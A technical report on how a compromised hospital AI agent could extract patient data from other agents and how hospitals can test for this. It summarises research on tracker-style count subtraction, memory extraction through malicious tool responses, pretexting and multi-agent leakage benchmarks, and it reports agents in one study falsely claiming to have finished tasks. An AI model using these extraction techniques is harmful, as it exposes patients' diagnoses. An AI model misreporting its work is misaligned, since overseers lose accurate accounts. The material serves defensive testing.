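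Lee and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning. In 8 to 30 per cent of the cases where a model fetched identifiers, it acknowledged that it was accessing protected information and went ahead anyway. These figures are rough, because the two raters agreed only 54 per cent of the time on this category. Many of the other explanations cited the user's instructions or a plan to gather everything before answering.

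The attacker might do even better as an agent than as a user, because agents tend to treat requests from other agents as authorized, but Lee and colleagues did not test this. A false reason leaves useful evidence because the attacker has to write it down. If the scheduling agent claims that a referral is stuck, the referral queue should contain a stuck referral. If it claims to have approval, someone should have a record of granting it. A program outside the answering agent can check both claims.

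### Assembling a record from small answers

An attacker can ask for a little information at a time and combine the answers. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, distinguishes two ways that answers can reveal a fact none of them states: inference, where one answer is enough to deduce the fact, and composition, where the fact emerges only from combining two or more answers. The survey finds that checks on individual steps address composition least well.

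When only one agent answers the queries, the attacker mainly has to keep asking and avoid getting the same records again. *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program called ToolSiphon that automates this. Its target was an agent with ten tools, one of which searched 200 records from HealthCareMagic, a collection of online medical consultations. ToolSiphon could only send questions and read the final answers.

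After each answer, the program picked out specific new terms, such as the name of a condition, and built the next question around some of them. When a line of questioning stopped producing new terms, it moved to another. It also worded questions to fit the tool that held the target records, so that the agent would not search elsewhere.

With 200 questions, ToolSiphon recovered 74 per cent of the consultations when given only the target tool's purpose, and 82 per cent when also given rough descriptions of the agent's other tools. A compromised hospital agent could get similar descriptions from other agents' A2A cards. Without ToolSiphon's two techniques, the same number of questions recovered 24 per cent.

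These results apply only partly to hospitals. The attack used one question for every record in the collection, so it doesn't show that a few questions could extract the records of 400,000 patients. The tool it targeted also searched by topic. A chart tool that requires a patient's record number would force the attacker to specify each patient, and would make the questions easier to count. A tool that finds "similar cases" for clinicians is closer to the one that Zang and colleagues attacked.

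Each question an extraction program sends can look like normal clinical work, but the series looks odd because it jumps between conditions without staying on any patient's problem. After asking about a cough, a normal user might ask how to treat a cold, while the program might ask about heart disease.

An attacker who can query several answering agents can combine facts that the hospital has deliberately kept apart. Suppose the patient-messaging agent in the invented hospital will match a name to an account number, and the billing agent will list the drug codes charged to an account. The scheduling agent asks each agent one question and learns that a named patient takes a drug used almost only for HIV, even though neither agent has disclosed a diagnosis.

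*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) tested this between agents. Each answering agent had a different synthetic table, and an attacking agent questioned them in turn. In one example, the first table matched customer numbers to names, the second listed purchases, and the third held insurance claims. Together they showed that a man with no diagnosed heart condition had bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, which suggested he was checking himself for heart trouble.

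In a balanced set of 119 harmful and harmless scenarios, the attacker succeeded in more than 60 per cent of the sensitive cases when the answering agents only reasoned step by step about each request. This rate is close to an upper limit, because the researchers gave the attacker a correct plan for which facts to collect. A compromised agent would have to work out the plan itself, although the obvious links in a hospital, such as record numbers and account numbers, are not hard to guess.

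Answering agents can refuse more of these questions if they consider what the asker may already know. In the same experiment, agents that did this blocked 89 to 97 per cent of sensitive questions, but their success on harmless tasks fell to between 53 and 62 per cent, from 65 to 76 per cent under lighter safeguards. A second defence let agents share their question histories and let any of them veto an answer. It blocked 86 to 90 per cent of sensitive questions and kept success on harmless tasks at 66 to 70 per cent. Lower success on harmless tasks would matter in hospitals because staff also match records across departments to find billing errors and dangerous drug combinations.

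Limiting how much each agent leaks is not enough to protect patient data. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) formalizes this problem for agents that work in a chain. It measures the leakage from agent *i* as I(Oᵢ; Sᵢ), the mutual information between the agent's output Oᵢ and its private data Sᵢ, which is roughly how much someone learns about the data by seeing the output. Even if every agent keeps its leakage below a limit εᵢ, the output of the whole chain can reveal significantly more.

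Suppose one hospital agent returns the bed a patient is in, and another returns the diagnosis for each bed. A compromised agent that queries both can work out a named patient's diagnosis, which neither answer reveals alone. Each log contains only one harmless-looking query, so an investigator would have to match the logs by patient and by the agent that sent the queries to see what the attacker collected.

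### Subtracting one count from another

An agent can use two counts to work out a patient's diagnosis. A hospital may let agents request counts even when it doesn't let them open records, because counts don't include names.

In this invented example, a ward has 30 patients, and the chart-summary agent refuses to give any count below 10. The scheduling agent asks how many patients on the ward have HIV, and the answer is 12. It then asks for the same count excluding patients born in 1961, and the answer is 11. The scheduling agent knows from the appointment book that only one patient on the ward was born in 1961. Since 12 − 11 = 1, that patient has HIV. If the second answer had also been 12, the attacker would have learned that the patient has no recorded HIV diagnosis.

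The minimum group size does not prevent this because the chart-summary agent applies it to each answer separately, and both answers are above 10. Subtracting one answer from the other gives the attacker information about the single person who is in only one of the groups. Raising the minimum to 100 would not help, because the attacker could ask about the whole hospital instead, where the subtraction might be 1,812 − 1,811.

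The attacker can also ask for the same count before and after a patient leaves the ward. If nobody else has arrived, left or received a new diagnosis in the meantime, any change in the count comes from that patient. A scheduling agent is well placed to know when patients arrive and leave.

Computer scientists studied this problem in statistical databases in the 1970s. In *The Tracker*, Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979) examined databases that refuse to report on small groups, and called a condition that gets around the refusal a "tracker". The ward example uses an individual tracker, which Schlörer had described earlier. The attacker must know something that singles out the patient, in this case the year of birth.

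Denning and colleagues added a general tracker, which can find the size of any small group. Suppose that a database has N patients and a minimum group size of n. It also refuses groups larger than N − n, since an attacker could subtract one of those from the total. Let C be the small group that the attacker wants to count. The attacker chooses a group T with between 2n and N − 2n members, such as all women, and writes T′ for everyone outside it. Then:

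|C| = |C ∪ T| + |C ∪ T′| − |T| − |T′|

The first two terms count everybody in the database once and the members of C a second time. The last two terms subtract everybody once, which leaves the number of people in C.

Suppose the invented hospital's 400,000 patients include 205,000 women and 195,000 men. The attacker wants to know whether a particular man, whom it can identify by birth date and postcode, has HIV. It asks how many patients are either women or people with HIV who match his description, and gets 205,001. It then asks the same question with men in place of women, and gets 195,000 because he is already counted among the men. The two counts add up to 400,001, one more than the number of patients, so he has HIV. Each count covers about half the hospital, so any minimum group size high enough to block these queries would also block useful statistics. Denning and colleagues found that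 almost all databases have a general tracker and that it is almost always easy to find.

The evidence for this method comes from databases, but the arithmetic is the same for an agent that turns questions into database queries and returns exact counts. An agent that estimates or miscounts would make the subtraction unreliable, but a hospital would probably not want to rely on such errors for protection. Adding random noise can help, but if each answer gets fresh noise, it tends to average out over many queries. *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, under one such scheme, an adversary's error in reconstructing protected values fell from 2.8 to 0.6 per cent as queries accumulated.

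In the logs, subtraction appears as two counts that differ by one condition, or as the same count repeated before and after an admission or discharge. A general tracker also uses an unusual condition, such as all women plus anyone with a certain birth date, postcode and diagnosis, which few real tasks require. An attacker can make the pair harder to spot by waiting several days between the counts or by asking two agents for one count each.

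### Drawing earlier cases out of an agent's memory

Some agents store the questions they have handled and retrieve similar ones as examples when a new question arrives. An attacker can ask questions that resemble the stored ones and try to make the agent repeat the examples it retrieves, without knowing the earlier patients' names.

*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) tested an attack of this kind, called MEXTRA, on EHRAgent, which writes code to answer questions about electronic health records, and RAP, an online-shopping agent. Each agent had 200 earlier queries in memory. The attacker had only basic knowledge of how each agent worked and used a program to generate 30 prompts. These asked for the examples the agent had retrieved from memory, and varied enough to bring up different ones. They extracted 50 of the stored queries from EHRAgent and 26 from RAP.

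A stored medical query can contain a patient's identity and reveal what a clinician wanted to find out. The attack extracted 31 queries when EHRAgent's memory held 50 (62 per cent) and 59 when it held 500 (about 12 per cent). Deleting old entries therefore reduces the number of queries leaked but gives little protection to the patients whose queries remain.

These agents kept all users' queries in one shared memory. Many commercial systems now give each user a separate memory, which blocks this attack because a malicious user can retrieve only their own entries. *Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that gets around this separation through a malicious tool that the victim's agent uses.

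When an agent calls a tool, it may include information from its memory in the request. A booking tool, for example, might receive the health problem that led to the appointment. In the attack, the tool's first response contains an instruction to send back what the agent remembers. Later responses contain only topics, and each topic makes the agent retrieve related memories and include them in its next call. The instruction doesn't interfere with the memory search because it is sent separately from the topics.

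Gao and colleagues tested the attack on a memory containing 200 consultations from HealthCareMagic. The attack extracted 80 per cent of the consultations from an agent based on GPT-5-mini when users called the tool often, and 47 per cent when they called it only 20 times. Earlier methods, adapted to work through a tool, extracted at most 30 per cent from the same agent. The share extracted rose from about 60 per cent when the agent retrieved two memories per search to 90.5 per cent when it retrieved six.

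The attack was not well hidden in the main test. The agent properly answered only 61.5 per cent of users' questions, so staff might notice a sudden rise in failures. Its repeated requests to the tool would also visibly contain far more patient information than the service needed.

Neither experiment had one agent extract another's memory, but a compromised agent could take the place of the malicious tool. If the chart-summary agent asks a compromised scheduling agent when a patient's next visit is, the scheduling agent can reply with text that sets off the same process. An access map that shows only what the scheduling agent can ask for would omit this attack, because the chart-summary agent sends the first message.

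Giving each user a separate memory may also protect patient data less when the users are agents rather than people. If the chart-summary agent treats the scheduling agent as one user, that user's memory can cover every patient the scheduling agent has asked about for months. An attacker who takes over the scheduling agent could obtain summaries from long before the compromise. A separate memory for each patient or task would prevent this, but the chart-summary agent would learn less from earlier work.

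Extraction from memory is particularly hard to trace because the agent doesn't need to open a chart. The record system would log only the original look-up, which might be months old and legitimate. Investigators would need a log of what the agent retrieved from its memory. That log would also help if an attacker had poisoned the memory so that the agent returned the wrong patient's record.

### Inferring training data from a model

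The last mechanism targets what a model learned in training. Athni mentions two forms. In membership inference, an attacker tries to determine whether a particular person's data was in the training set. In model inversion, the attacker uses the model's outputs to reconstruct information about the people in that set.

Membership in a model's training data can be sensitive by itself. If a hospital trained a model only on patients from its HIV clinic, showing that someone was in the training data reveals that the person attended the clinic.

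Simple questions can reveal private information, as a study of genomic databases showed. A beacon is a web service that answers only "yes" or "no" when asked whether anyone in a collection of genomes has a certain genetic variant at a certain position. *Privacy Risks from Genomic Data-Sharing Beacons* (Shringarpure and Bustamante, 2015) showed that someone who already has a person's genome can use these answers to find out whether that person is in the collection.

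The attacker asks about variants that the person carries. If the person is in the beacon, every answer should be "yes", apart from errors in reading the genome. If not, some answers will be "no", though some will still be "yes" because other people carry the same variants. Suppose each variant has a 90 per cent chance of appearing in a beacon that doesn't include the person. If the variants were independent, the probability of fifty "yes" answers would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. Many real variants are so common that a "yes" reveals almost nothing, which means the attacker must ask more questions.

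In simulations, Shringarpure and Bustamante needed about 5,000 queries to identify a member of a beacon with 1,000 people, and only 250 for a beacon they built from 65 people's genomes. On an existing beacon, 1,000 queries were enough to detect one person's genome. The beacons allowed all of these queries, and none of the answers named anyone. But the attacker must already have the target's genome, which a scheduling agent is unlikely to have.

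Current language models are harder to attack this way. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan et al., 2024) found that such attacks barely beat random guessing in most settings tested. Many of them also rely on the probabilities a model assigns to text, and an answering agent would normally send only its answer. The risk is higher if a hospital trains a model repeatedly on a small set of its own notes, because the model is then more likely to memorise them.

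Reconstructing a whole patient record by model inversion also looks unrealistic for most hospital agents. *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson et al., 2014) demonstrated a narrower attack, which predicted a patient's genetic markers from some information about the patient and a model that recommends doses of the blood thinner warfarin. Part of this prediction came from the general relationship between genes and doses, so the attack could also work for people whose data was not in the training set.

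In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, Lehman and colleagues (2021) looked for patient information more directly. They trained BERT, an early language model, on hospital notes and tried to recover patients' names and the conditions associated with them. Simple methods recovered nothing meaningful, but the researchers warned that more sophisticated attacks might succeed.

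Many hospital agents can't reveal the hospital's patient data from training, because they use a general model that never trained on it and look up records as needed. A compromised scheduling agent would get more by asking the chart-summary agent for a chart than by probing its model with thousands of questions. Training data becomes a more attractive target if the hospital restricts access to its records but lets many agents query a model trained on notes from a sensitive clinic. Such an attack would leave no entries in the record system's access log, so the only evidence would be the questions, probably many small variations on the details of one person.

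## Testing whether an agent gives patient data to an agent that asks

SwarmLeak (Farajidizaji et al.) is the closest published test of this attack. Attackers posed as colleagues in a group chat, and the share of runs with a leak ranged from zero to 99.4 per cent, depending on which model answered. A hospital therefore can't infer its own exposure from published figures and has to test the agents it runs.

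### Five models under one confidentiality policy

The experiment has 24 scenarios, six each from health care, law, finance and software engineering. The health care scenarios cover three work situations, including a failed home-care referral and the follow-up of delayed test results. Each situation has one version in which all the agents are peers and another in which the attacker leads the team. Every agent has one assigned record and a look-up tool that returns only that record. The attacker therefore has to ask for the other agent's record, as it would in a hospital with correctly set permissions.

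With seven pretexts in every scenario, each answering model went through 168 runs against a single attacker:

| Answering model | Runs with at least one field leaked | Average share of the five fields leaked | Runs with a protected field retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning (NVIDIA) | 99.4% | 85.4% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B (Alibaba) | 98.8% | 91.9% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS 120B (OpenAI) | 58.9% | 37.7% | 95.2% |
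| GLM 5.2 (Z.ai) | 0.6% | 0.1% | 64.3% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B (Meta) | 0% | 0% | 9.5% |

These figures combine all four fields of work, and the paper gives no separate rates for health care. Those rates would be imprecise anyway, because only 42 of each model's 168 runs were set in a hospital.

A model's size is a poor guide to whether it will leak patient data. Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters and never leaked, while GPT-OSS has 120 billion and leaked in more than half its runs. Settings may explain part of the difference between models, because Muse Glimmer always reasons before it replies and the researchers had switched reasoning off for GLM 5.2 and Nemotron. All five models are open-weight, so the table is little evidence of how the large proprietary models that a hospital might buy would behave.

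A test needs to count retrieval and disclosure separately. GLM 5.2 retrieved protected data in 64.3 per cent of runs but leaked only once, and only a single field. A tester who looked only at the chat would miss these look-ups and rate the model almost safe, although a later question could still extract the data. Muse Glimmer rarely retrieved anything, so there was less to extract.

One recorded GLM 5.2 run also shows a gap in the scoring. The attacker suggested that the answering agent privately compare its patient's record with two blocked referrals. The answering agent retrieved all five fields and offered to report only whether there was a match. The researchers recorded no disclosure because they counted only protected values that appeared in the answering agent's messages. But an attacker who supplies a name and a date of birth and is told that they match has learned something about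 a patient. A hospital's test should count such confirmations as disclosures.

A single attacking agent is enough for a first test, since four attackers did no better than one. With GPT-OSS, the leak rate fell from 58.9 per cent with one attacker to 44.6 per cent with four.

Farajidizaji and colleagues think their leak rates are probably too low. The tests limited what attackers could claim, and each run stopped at the first leak, so nobody knows how much more an attacker could have obtained by continuing. On the other hand, the only defence was a policy in the answering agent's instructions, and a hospital would normally have others.

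### Calling the recipient an agent

A test in which a person asks the questions may underestimate how much data another agent could get. *The Interlocutor Effect* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) examined whether models disclose more when their instructions describe the recipient as an AI agent. Four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large) were given up to 222 scenarios, 50 of them in health care. Each prompt contained a synthetic record and the same data policy. Only the required format and the sentence about the recipient changed. The format was either plain text or JSON, a layout of labelled fields that programs often use to exchange data.

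| Recipient and format | Responses that leaked, health care | Responses that leaked, all fields of work |
|---|---|---|
| Human, plain text | 59.0% | 83.3% |
| Agent, plain text | 83.0% | 94.8% |
| Human, JSON | 61.5% | 82.6% |
| Agent, JSON | 71.5% | 83.1% |

In plain text, calling the recipient an agent raised leakage in health care by 24 percentage points. With JSON, the gap nearly disappeared overall but was still 10 points in health care. With at most 200 health care responses in each condition, a 10-point gap is only about twice its standard error, so the true gap could easily be much smaller or somewhat larger. Still, a hospital should not assume that a structured format will protect patient data.

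The differences between the rows are more informative than the rates, which are high because every scenario asked for personal information directly or tried to draw it out indirectly. In a separate evaluation without adversarial requests, 12 per cent of responses leaked personal information.

It is less clear that the word "agent" causes the difference. A further experiment on GPT-4o with 100 scenarios added a human software engineer as a third kind of recipient. The model leaked an average of 4.2 fields to an ordinary user, 4.8 to the engineer and 5.0 to the agent. The difference between the engineer and the agent could easily be due to chance (p = 0.259), so the model may be less careful with any recipient that sounds technical. The evidence that it leaks more to the engineer than to the ordinary user (p = 0.030) is weaker than the same evidence for the agent (p = 0.006), because only the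 agent's result would remain significant after correcting for the three comparisons.

The result also depends on the model. The largest figure in the abstract, a rise of 23 points, comes from Llama 3.3 70B, but a controlled follow-up on that model found no reliable effect (p = 0.558). The 24-point rise in health care combines data from all four models, so it includes Llama's results.

El Yagoubi and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis for further work, that safety training, which consists mostly of conversations with people, creates internal components that withhold personal data only when the recipient seems human. In a pilot study, they switched off one such component in a smaller Llama model, which then disclosed a Social Security number it had previously withheld. Whether or not the hypothesis is right, a hospital should send its test requests from an agent's identity and in the format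 that its live agents use.

### Sharing more than the task needs

El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) also used *AgentLeak*, the benchmark mentioned earlier in connection with silent access, to measure how much agents overshare with each other. They ran 1,000 scenarios, a quarter of them in health care, on five models from 2024. In each scenario, a coordinating agent delegated work to another agent. Messages between the agents leaked data in 68.8 per cent of the 4,979 valid runs, and final outputs leaked data in 27.2 per cent. The gap was wider in health care, at 87.1 against 24.7 per cent.

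These numbers depend on a strict definition of a leak. A typical record in the benchmark has 29 sensitive fields, and the task needs three of them. If a message between agents contains any of the other 26, the run counts as a leak, even if both agents belong to the same hospital and no outsider sees the message. The researchers describe a scheduling agent that returned a clean appointment confirmation but had sent the patient's complete medical record to a verification agent. They say that the benchmark mainly measures this kind of excess sharing, and that it is not necessarily a breach of confidentiality.

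For the attack in this report, however, the difference between sharing too much data and a breach largely disappears. If the verification agent is compromised, the attacker gets the complete record without asking for it. The 87.1 per cent is best read as the share of test runs in which a compromised recipient might have received data it did not need.

The definition is also not entirely consistent. The formal version exempts the fields a task needs, but a table of definitions treats every field in the record as unauthorized to pass between agents. If the scoring followed the table, a message containing only a name the task needs could count as a leak, and the leak rate would be too high.

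Attacks made little difference to the leak rate for messages between agents, which was 69.3 per cent without an attack, 70.6 per cent under weak attacks and 66.3 per cent under strong ones. El Yagoubi and colleagues report an attack success rate of 79.9 per cent, but this counts any leak during an attack, including leaks that would have happened anyway. Separate tests of four software frameworks without attacks gave rates of 28 to 35 per cent. The researchers attribute the gap between these rates and the 68.8 per cent in their main tests to attacks, but their own breakdown contradicts this. Differences in how the tests were set up probably matter more. A hospital's test needs ordinary requests as well as hostile ones so that the hospital can tell how much the attacks add to the leak rate.

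Leak rates varied by model here too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked data between agents in 28.1 per cent of runs, and Mistral Large did so in 96.2 per cent. GPT-4o leaked data between agents in 76.8 per cent of runs but in its final outputs in only 17.2 per cent, so testing only its final outputs would have been especially misleading.

A filter on final outputs can make leaks between agents harder to see. In a smaller set of scenarios without attacks, such a filter cut leaks in final outputs from 48 to 1 per cent, but leaks in messages and shared memory stayed at 31 per cent. An instruction to protect privacy reduced those internal leaks only to 29 per cent. The researchers then built a program that removed unneeded fields from messages and memory before the other agent could read them. In 120 scenarios, it reduced internal leaks from 31.5 to 2.4 per cent, but the agents completed 73.9 per cent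 of tasks, down from 78.6 per cent. In most of the lost tasks, the agents had a legitimate reason to share data.

### Telling the answering agent whom to trust

Hospitals may want their agents to trust one another so that work goes smoothly, but *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reports that more trust produces more leakage. In its tests, one agent holds a secret, usually a password, and another agent tries to get it or needs it for a task. The 1,488 exchanges cover 19 scenes set at a gold company, on a deep-sea expedition and in a colony on Mars, and none involves patient records.

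The experiment set trust at three levels. From the lowest level to the highest, the share of exchanges with a leak rose from 5 to 71 per cent for Llama-3-8B, from 12 to 50 per cent for DeepSeek, from 13 to 56 per cent for Qwen and from 5 to 41 per cent for GPT.

Part of this result comes from the experiment's design, because the researchers used the answering agent's instructions to set its level of trust. In one condition, the agent reads that it trusts a colleague called Jay very much, and in another, that it does not trust him at all. Their description of the method also links higher trust to looser checks and more detailed answers. An agent that discloses more when told it trusts Jay is partly following instructions. The experiment doesn't show that agents come to trust each other by working together and then leak more.

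Some of the leaks were arguably the right decision. In one scene, a warehouse is on fire and an employee needs the password to save the gold. In another, the person who stays in a submersible needs the code to let a colleague back in. The main measure counts any disclosure of sensitive information, so it does not distinguish good judgement in an emergency from carelessness. The numbers for single scenes are also unstable because there are only about four exchanges for each combination of scene, model, software framework and trust level.

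Unexpected or urgent requests led to leaks in 41 per cent of exchanges, compared with 20 per cent when the asking agent openly impersonated somebody. An urgent clinical request may therefore be a harder test for a hospital's agent than an obvious fraud. The leak rate also depended on the software that connected the agents. With DeepSeek as the model and trust at its lowest, the rate was 12 per cent under the AgentScope framework and 38 per cent under AutoGen, a difference that a test of the model alone would miss.

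Xu and colleagues also tried two defences. The first splits a secret among several agents, so that a requester needs answers from more than one of them. At high trust, this reduced leaks from 50 to 39 per cent for DeepSeek and from 71 to 38 per cent for Llama. At low trust, it increased them from 12 to 21 per cent for DeepSeek and from 5 to 15 per cent for Llama. The researchers attribute the increase to the extra messages that the method requires. Splitting suits passwords, which are useless until someone has enough of the pieces, but it suits patient charts less well because a single diagnosis is already sensitive.

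The other defence is a guardian agent that checks a reply against policy before the answering agent sends it. The guardian can approve the reply, shorten it, block it or ask for verification. With the guardian, leaks at high trust fell to 40 per cent for DeepSeek and 36 per cent for Llama. Either defence might be worth adding to others, but a hospital could not rely on one that still lets through more than a third of these requests.

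### Two weeks in a live laboratory

Most of these experiments start each run with an empty memory and a prepared scene, but in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), agents ran continuously for two weeks. *Caging the Agents* cites this study for the 124 e-mail records that agents retrieved for a stranger. The six agents ran on two models, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. They had lasting memory, e-mail accounts, file storage and a chat service, and could run commands on their own machines. Twenty researchers talked to them, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes as attackers.

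The researchers describe eleven cases in detail. The agents obeyed people who did not own them, disclosed sensitive information and were vulnerable to identity spoofing. Unsafe practices also spread from one agent to another. The paper also reports several failed attempts.

The study does not report leak rates, and any rates would have been unreliable because the researchers chose their attacks freely and changed them as they went. People started most of the agents' actions, so the study did not test a network of agents working alone. It is valuable because the agents kept their memories, dealt with several people at once and could change their own instructions, conditions that scripted tests tend to leave out.

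In several cases, agents reported completing a task when the state of the computer showed that they had not. One agent disabled its e-mail program to protect a secret, without reliably checking that the secret was gone. A tester should therefore use the messages and access logs to determine whether an agent disclosed something, and never ask the agent.

### Building the test

A hospital can combine the useful parts of these experiments. The test should run in a separate copy of the live system, with the same models, instructions, tools, permissions and connecting software, but with invented patients. Outgoing e-mail and data sent to other organisations should not leave this copy.

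Before the test, people who know the work must decide which fields each task needs. In AgentLeak, two experts independently rated how necessary each field was on a four-point scale, and the researchers allowed a field only if both experts considered it at least probably necessary. Agreement was good in health care, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The hospital can later use its lists of necessary fields to decide what its agents may return to each other.

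The invented records then need canary values. AgentLeak uses three kinds: strings that appear nowhere else, realistic identifiers such as a record number in the correct format, and facts in ordinary language, which a tester can recognise even if an agent rewords them. For example, a hospital might write that an invented patient broke a wrist falling out of a pear tree in 2019. If another agent mentions a wrist injury from picking fruit, the tester can be fairly sure it came from that record.

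The third kind is essential. In the benchmark, exact matching of unique strings found only 8 per cent of leaks, and searches for known formats found another 10 per cent. The remaining 82 per cent were rewordings that only a language model acting as a judge detected. These shares are approximate, because the counts behind them total 226 leaks, while about 3,400 runs leaked between agents. But if they are even roughly right, a search for exact strings would miss most of what an agent gives away.

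Varying the canary values by location also helps testers trace a leak. If the billing agent's copy of a record has one invented telephone number and the chart has another, the number in a leaked message shows which copy the data came from. Canary values in a test copy have a different purpose from decoy records, which sit in the live system to catch a real attacker.

A realistic role matters as much as a realistic record. In the invented hospital, the test version of the scheduling agent should keep its real name, credentials and message format when it writes to the chart-summary agent. The chart-summary agent's instructions should not mention a test. Farajidizaji and colleagues checked automatically that their prompts did not reveal the simulation. Some models in their study refused to play the attacker, so a hospital may have to try several models for that role.

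The requests should come in matched sets. For an interpreter booking, a set might look like this:

- an ordinary request for the patient's preferred language
- a request for the language and the full medication history, with no reason
- the same request with a plausible reason, such as a stuck referral
- the same request with a false claim of approval or an invented emergency
- a question that asks the answering agent only to confirm a diagnosis

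The ordinary request shows whether the agent still does its job, since an agent that refuses everything would leak nothing but be useless. The other requests show how much each kind of pressure adds to the leak rate. The requests with false approval or an invented emergency test tactics that SwarmLeak barred its attackers from using.

Testers should run every set many times, because the same model can answer the same request differently. Some runs should start with an empty memory and others after several days of simulated work, since an agent may disclose what it remembers from an earlier task. Runs should continue after the first leak to show how much of a record an attacker can collect and whether the agent also discloses other patients' data. A few people should also spend some days attacking the system freely, as in the live laboratory, and turn the attacks that work into new scripted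 requests.

### Scoring retrieval and disclosure

Each run needs two separate scores. One records whether the answering agent retrieved a field that the task did not need, according to the log of its tool calls. The other records whether such a field, or a confirmation of it, appeared in any message to another agent. The two scores together point to the cause:

| Unneeded field retrieved in this run | Unneeded field disclosed | What the tester should look at |
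|---|---|---|
| No | No | Whether the agent also completed the ordinary request |
| Yes | No | Why it made the look-up, and whether a further question gets the value out |
| Yes | Yes | Permissions and the agent's choice of fields |
| No | Yes | Memory, earlier conversations or data that another agent supplied |

The last row covers an agent that discloses a diagnosis it did not look up during the run. Tighter control of the record system would not have prevented the disclosure, because the agent already had the information. The tester has to find out where the information was stored.

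A language model can do most of the reading, but when leaks are rare, most of the replies it flags may be harmless. The full detection system in AgentLeak wrongly flagged 4.8 per cent of harmless text segments and found about 93 per cent of the leaks. Suppose a hospital used a system with these error rates to check 1,000 replies, 6 of which contained a leak. The system would find 5 or 6 of the leaks and also flag about 48 harmless replies. Without a human check, the hospital would estimate its leak rate at more than 5 per cent, when the true rate was 0.6 per cent. A person should read every flagged reply, and a sample of the rest to look for leaks the system missed.

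The main result should be the leak rate, the share of test runs in which the answering agent discloses at least one protected field. Testers should report it separately for each type of request and each pair of agents, because an average can hide a serious weakness. If 24 scenarios have an average leak rate of 0.6 per cent but all the leaks come from one of them, that scenario leaks in 14.4 per cent of its runs. An attacker who found it would have a 95 per cent chance of success within 20 attempts.

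### How many runs are enough

A test without a leak does not prove that the leak rate is zero. If an agent leaks in a share *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no leak in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With 300 runs, *p* is 0.0099, or just under 1 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives a quick approximation. An agent that leaks once in every hundred runs would pass a test of 300 runs about one time in twenty. By the same reasoning, Farajidizaji and colleagues warn that Muse Glimmer's 336 runs without a leak, half of them against four attackers, cannot rule out a leak rate of about 1 per cent.

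Even a low rate matters if an attacker can keep trying. At the 0.6 per cent that GLM 5.2 showed, the chance of at least one leak in 500 independent attempts is:

1 − (1 − 0.006)⁵⁰⁰ = 1 − 0.994⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.049 ≈ 0.95

The attacker has an even chance of at least one leak after about 115 attempts. In the invented hospital, a scheduling agent that sends one request for each of its 120 daily appointments would make 500 requests in just over four days, without sending more messages than usual. The 0.6 per cent leak rate is also uncertain, because it comes from one leak in 168 runs. The same calculation for a single leak gives an upper limit of about 2.8 per cent.

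The two sums can be combined to show what a clean test is worth against a patient attacker:

| Test runs without a leak | Highest leak rate still plausible (95% limit) | Chance of a leak in 500 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Almost 100% |
| 100 | 3.0% | Almost 100% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 78% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 39% |

The right-hand column is a worst case, since the true rate may be much lower than the limit. But it shows that testing alone cannot prove an agent is safe to expose to unlimited requests. The hospital also has to restrict how many requests another agent can make and what each request can return.

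Real runs are not fully independent, so the limits in the table are too optimistic. Testing ten requests thirty times each reveals less than testing 300 different requests once each, because an agent that refuses a request once will probably refuse it again. An attacker gains nothing by repeating a request that the agent always refuses, but one who can vary the wording and learn from each refusal may need far fewer than 500 attempts.

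Cost should not be the main obstacle to testing. El Yagoubi and colleagues estimate that reproducing their whole benchmark would cost 400 to 600 dollars in model fees. A hospital will probably spend more on the staff time needed to write realistic scenarios and read the flagged replies.

The hospital should repeat the test whenever a supplier changes the model, the instructions, a tool or the connecting software, because any of these changes may alter the result completely. A small difference between two tests is weak evidence that the agent's behaviour has changed. Suppose an agent leaked twice in 300 runs before an update and six times in 300 afterwards. If both versions were equally likely to leak, a split at least that uneven would still occur more than a quarter of the time, so the hospital would need more runs to tell whether the update had made things worse. In the meantime, it could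 keep the old version in service or withdraw the agent's access to the fields that leaked.

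## Deciding what each request may return

Testing cannot prove that an agent is safe to expose to unlimited requests, so a hospital also has to limit what a successful request can return. It has five main ways to do this, listed from strongest to weakest. The ranking is based on how little each control depends on a language model's judgement, not on a test comparing all five.

| Control | What a compromised asking agent can still get | Main cost |
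|---|---|---|
| Remove the tool from agents that do not need it | Nothing through those agents | Staff or other software must do the work |
| Bind each retrieval to an asker, a patient and a task | Data about patients in its current tasks | Exceptions cause delays |
| Return fixed fields instead of free text | The listed fields | Someone must write and maintain the lists |
| Put a gate before retrieval | Whatever the gate wrongly approves | Some necessary look-ups fail |
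| Instruct the model | Whatever it can persuade the model to give | Little to set up, but some models then skip necessary look-ups |

### What "minimum necessary" requires

One starting point is HIPAA's minimum necessary standard, which generally requires US hospitals to limit the use and disclosure of patient data to what the purpose requires. For example, a billing agent preparing a claim for a broken wrist doesn't need the patient's psychiatric notes. But the standard exempts treatment, as Lee and colleagues point out in their study of silent access. Organisations also apply it by giving each role a set level of access, without reviewing each request.

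Both features make the standard less useful against this attack. A compromised triage agent can claim that almost anything it requests is for treatment. Role-based access can determine which data the scheduling agent may read, but not whether a particular look-up served a real booking. A hospital could therefore comply with the standard and still be vulnerable to the attack.

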